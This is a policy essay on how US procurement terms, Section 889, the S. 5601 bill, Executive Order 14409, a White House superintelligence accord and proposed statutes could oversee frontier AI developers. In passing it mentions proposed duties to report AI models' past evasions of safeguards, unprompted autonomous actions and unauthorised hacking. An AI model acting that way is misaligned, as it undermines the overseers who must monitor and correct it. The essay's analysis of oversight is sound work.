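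Strict terms can also attract mainly the developers that need them least. Suppose agencies will buy only from developers that pay for outside tests of dangerous capabilities before every public release. Suppose also that federal business is worth $80 million a year to each of three invented developers. Ashdown already pays for such tests, so complying would cost it $5 million in paperwork. Birchall would have to delay its releases, which would cost it $400 million. Corley does almost no testing, and complying would cost it $900 million.

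Only Ashdown accepts the condition. Officials could truthfully report that every federal vendor passes outside tests, even though no developer has changed its practice. Agencies still benefit because their staff now use a tested model. If officials weakened the condition until its cost to Birchall fell to $60 million, Birchall would accept and change its practice, but Corley might still refuse. The developer whose releases worry officials most is therefore likely to be the hardest to persuade to accept the condition.

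The selection works differently when the government wants a developer to remove restrictions. An all-lawful-use term suits a developer with few limits of its own and is hardest to accept for one that cares about its limits. xAI reportedly accepted the term without negotiating exceptions, while Anthropic refused it and the department excluded the company. OpenAI is a partial counterexample because it accepted the term and still negotiated some restrictions. The government could reply that it needs suppliers willing to support lawful missions, and that a developer can accept the term and still test its models carefully.

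### Which developers have stayed out

Defenders of procurement conditions can point out that few large American developers have stayed out of the federal market. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner, SpaceX, have defence agreements from May 2026. Anthropic has no such agreement, but it still sells to civilian agencies such as HHS.

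Meta, which has no May agreement, seems to have the weakest federal ties of the five. GSA cleared its Llama models for agencies in September 2025, but agencies could download them for free, so Meta had little revenue to lose from the arrangement. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. If it has kept to that plan, it has nothing for an agency to buy and no customers through whom an agency could put pressure on it. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers are outside the federal market largely because the government wants to keep them out.

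The high participation rate is an advantage, because officials already have contracts with most of the American companies they would want to influence. But these companies agreed to terms that require little of them in training or release, so their participation doesn't show that they would stay if the terms became much stricter. Even one capable developer outside the system could still cause serious harm.

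### Section 889 as a model

Congress could make a company's private conduct a condition of any federal contract. It did this in Section 889, which bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment. The ban took effect in August 2020 and covers Huawei and ZTE equipment that is a substantial or essential part of any system. It also covers cameras and radios from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera when they are used for some security purposes. A company that sells desks to an agency can therefore lose the contract because it uses such cameras in a warehouse that serves only private customers.

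Huawei challenged the law as unconstitutional, and a federal judge in Texas upheld it in 2020. A similar statute for AI would also avoid the arguments over the Procurement Act, because Congress itself would have approved the condition.

A simple AI version would bar agencies from buying from any developer that released a frontier model without testing it. This would cover all of the developer's models, but the developer could still avoid the rule by giving up federal sales. A more ambitious version would bar agencies from contracting with any company that *uses* a model from such a developer. That would put pressure on developers that had never sold to the government.

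The pressure could be considerable. Take again the developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, for which outside tests of every new model would cost $550 million a year. If companies with federal contracts provide a tenth of its sales, or $5 billion, at a 20% profit margin, losing them all would cost the developer $1 billion a year in profit, so it would do better to accept the tests.

That calculation assumes that every contractor would drop the developer, but some would give up their federal contracts instead. A bank with one small Treasury contract might prefer to keep a model that thousands of its staff use. Contractors would also have to find out which model runs inside each piece of software they buy, and small contractors might struggle to do so. The original FAR clause for Section 889 bound subcontractors to the ban on *supplying* the equipment but not to the ban on *using* it,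 which limited both this burden and the law's reach.

Section 889 is an imperfect precedent in another way. Congress only wanted contractors to remove Huawei's equipment, which they can do even if Huawei never changes, whereas an AI version would succeed only if the developer changed its behaviour. It would also need an act of Congress, and a Congress willing to pass a law on AI testing could apply it to developers directly.

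### What S. 5601 would cover

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a more modest bill on 29 September 2026. S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would cover companies that meet two tests (The Vanguard USA, 2026). A company must have or be seeking Department of Defense contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. It must also either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract, counting affiliated companies, or use a model from a company that did.

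| Invented company | Defence AI contracts | Its own AI research over three years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier developer that sells to the military | $200 million | $6 billion | Covered, because it passes both tests itself |
| An integrator that builds on another company's model | $130 million | $40 million | Covered if the model's developer spent at least $1 billion |
| A frontier developer that declines all federal work | None | $9 billion | Not covered |

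The bill does not cover the developer that declines federal work, even though that developer spends the most on research. If the integrator built its army planning tool on that developer's model, the integrator would have to report to the department, but the developer would not. The integrator could pass on only what the developer agreed to tell it. If the developer refused to help, the integrator's best option might be to switch models.

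The bill closes some obvious loopholes. The department would add a company's contracts together, so splitting a $150 million deal into two would not avoid the threshold. A company that only bids would also be covered and would have to submit its security information with the bid. The department would get useful information early, but bidding would become more expensive for a developer unsure of winning. Coverage would depend heavily on how officials value a contract. If they counted the money obligated rather than the contract ceilings, OpenAI's known defence agreements would fall far below the threshold.

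Covered companies would have to describe how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of model weights, and recertify this information at least every 90 days. They would have to report acute national security risks, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. Vincent writes that the required information would also include past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions.

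These duties would fill much of the gap on incident reporting for the largest defence vendors, and they seem to extend beyond the product sold to the department. They would do less to protect model weights, because a company would have to disclose weak security but the bill's guidance on reducing insider threats would be voluntary. The bill would not require notice of training runs, set tests for a model to pass before release, or let the department stop development.

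Banks told Vincent that the bill would give the department the "visibility it needs" to stop insider threats. In an October letter to Hegseth and Vought, he similarly argued that AI companies' own security programmes could not handle the problem alone. IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* notes that the letter cited a former Google engineer's January conviction for economic espionage but identified no new case at the military's AI suppliers.

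The reporting duties on dangerous incidents came partly from an earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), which Gillibrand introduced in June. Representative Jackson of Texas proposed only voluntary guidance on insider threats in his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) to the annual defence bill, and expressly left contractors free to ignore it. A House subcommittee separately proposed a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents within the Department of Defense, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

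S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and it appears to have made no further progress by early December. Congress could add it to the annual defence bill, but in mid-November The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future as uncertain. If Congress does not enact S. 5601 before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

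### Two voluntary routes

President Trump has instead asked developers to cooperate. Under Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, agencies would design classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government early access to such a model and help choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive it early as well.

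Accounts differ on when that access begins. Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes 30 days of government access before the model's release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes up to 30 days of access before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. The difference matters because a developer may give partners a model well before releasing it to the public.

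The order does not tie its review to federal contracts. Wiley's section-by-section summary mentions no procurement condition, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The only funding Wiley describes is for grants to develop AI that finds software vulnerabilities. Developers can therefore join or skip the review whether or not they sell to agencies.

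Two law firms expect the order to have more effect than its voluntary form suggests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasises the institutions it creates, including the classified tests and the review period before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) says the order could lay the foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Agencies could strengthen the order by buying only models that had gone through the review, though developers could accept or decline that condition as they do any other procurement condition.

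Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). Representative Don Beyer objected that it still allowed companies to release powerful models (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Officials met the main developers in early August and produced a voluntary framework, but kept its text private. Nolan reported that this displeased smaller developers. A small developer may find it hard to prepare for tests without seeing the rules.

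The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, covers more of what a company does. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
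- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

This goes further than any current contract term. It applies across the whole company, and it covers training as well as unauthorised hacking by the company's own models. It also includes Anthropic, which the Department of Defense still excludes as a supplier, and Meta, which has little federal business to lose.

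The accord does not appear to be tied to contracts either. None of the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) makes federal sales conditional on compliance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two audits may measure different things.

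*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms partly as "police yourselves". The False Claims Act would apply to a broken promise only if an agency had made the accord a condition of payment. A company that falsely claimed in public to have completed an audit might face a consumer-protection case for deception, but one that withdrew from the accord would be much harder to sue.

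At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the signatory companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. None of these deadlines has passed, so it is too early to judge whether the companies are keeping their promises.

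The vice president defended the accord by saying that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Under a voluntary accord, the signatories can change their tests quickly as models improve, and six companies agreed to external audits in a year when Congress passed no general law requiring them. But the developers that most need an audit may be the least willing to sign. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train their own models, are not signatories, and neither is any foreign developer. The accord itself acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

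### What only a general statute could cover

A law could require testing even of a developer that wants nothing from the government. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced such a bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before their first release and after substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

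Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That is a good reason for the government to test nuclear or cyber capabilities, where much of the relevant knowledge is classified. It supports compulsory testing less strongly, because developers can volunteer for a classified review. A stronger argument for compulsion is that a voluntary review doesn't cover developers that decline it.

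U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte's proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would provide for federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* says the act would create a confidential channel for reporting incidents but omit the whistleblower protections of an earlier proposal. Employees who report a danger might therefore lose their jobs.

According to the forum post, the FRONTIER Act would also displace state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These duties apply whether or not a developer has a government contract. If a federal law displaced them without an equivalent, federal contracts would not fill the gap.

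The federal government has previously required notice of training runs without using contracts. In October 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry, to make companies report the training of models above a very large computing threshold, even if they had no federal business. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows that a duty based on an old statute can be almost as easy to remove as a contract term.

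Even a new statute would have limits. Congress can regulate a foreign developer that serves American customers, but would struggle to enforce a testing rule against one with no staff, assets or sales in the United States. It could punish an American developer for publishing dangerous weights, but could not recall copies already downloaded.

Limits on internal use and a power to halt development most clearly require general legislation. Export law already lets officials restrict some releases, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, but a developer can keep training a model it is barred from exporting. Congress could require a developer to stop using a dangerous model internally, or let an official pause a training run after a serious incident, with fines for noncompliance and a quick appeal to a court. A procurement officer can only threaten to stop buying,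 and a developer that has declined federal business has already accepted that loss.
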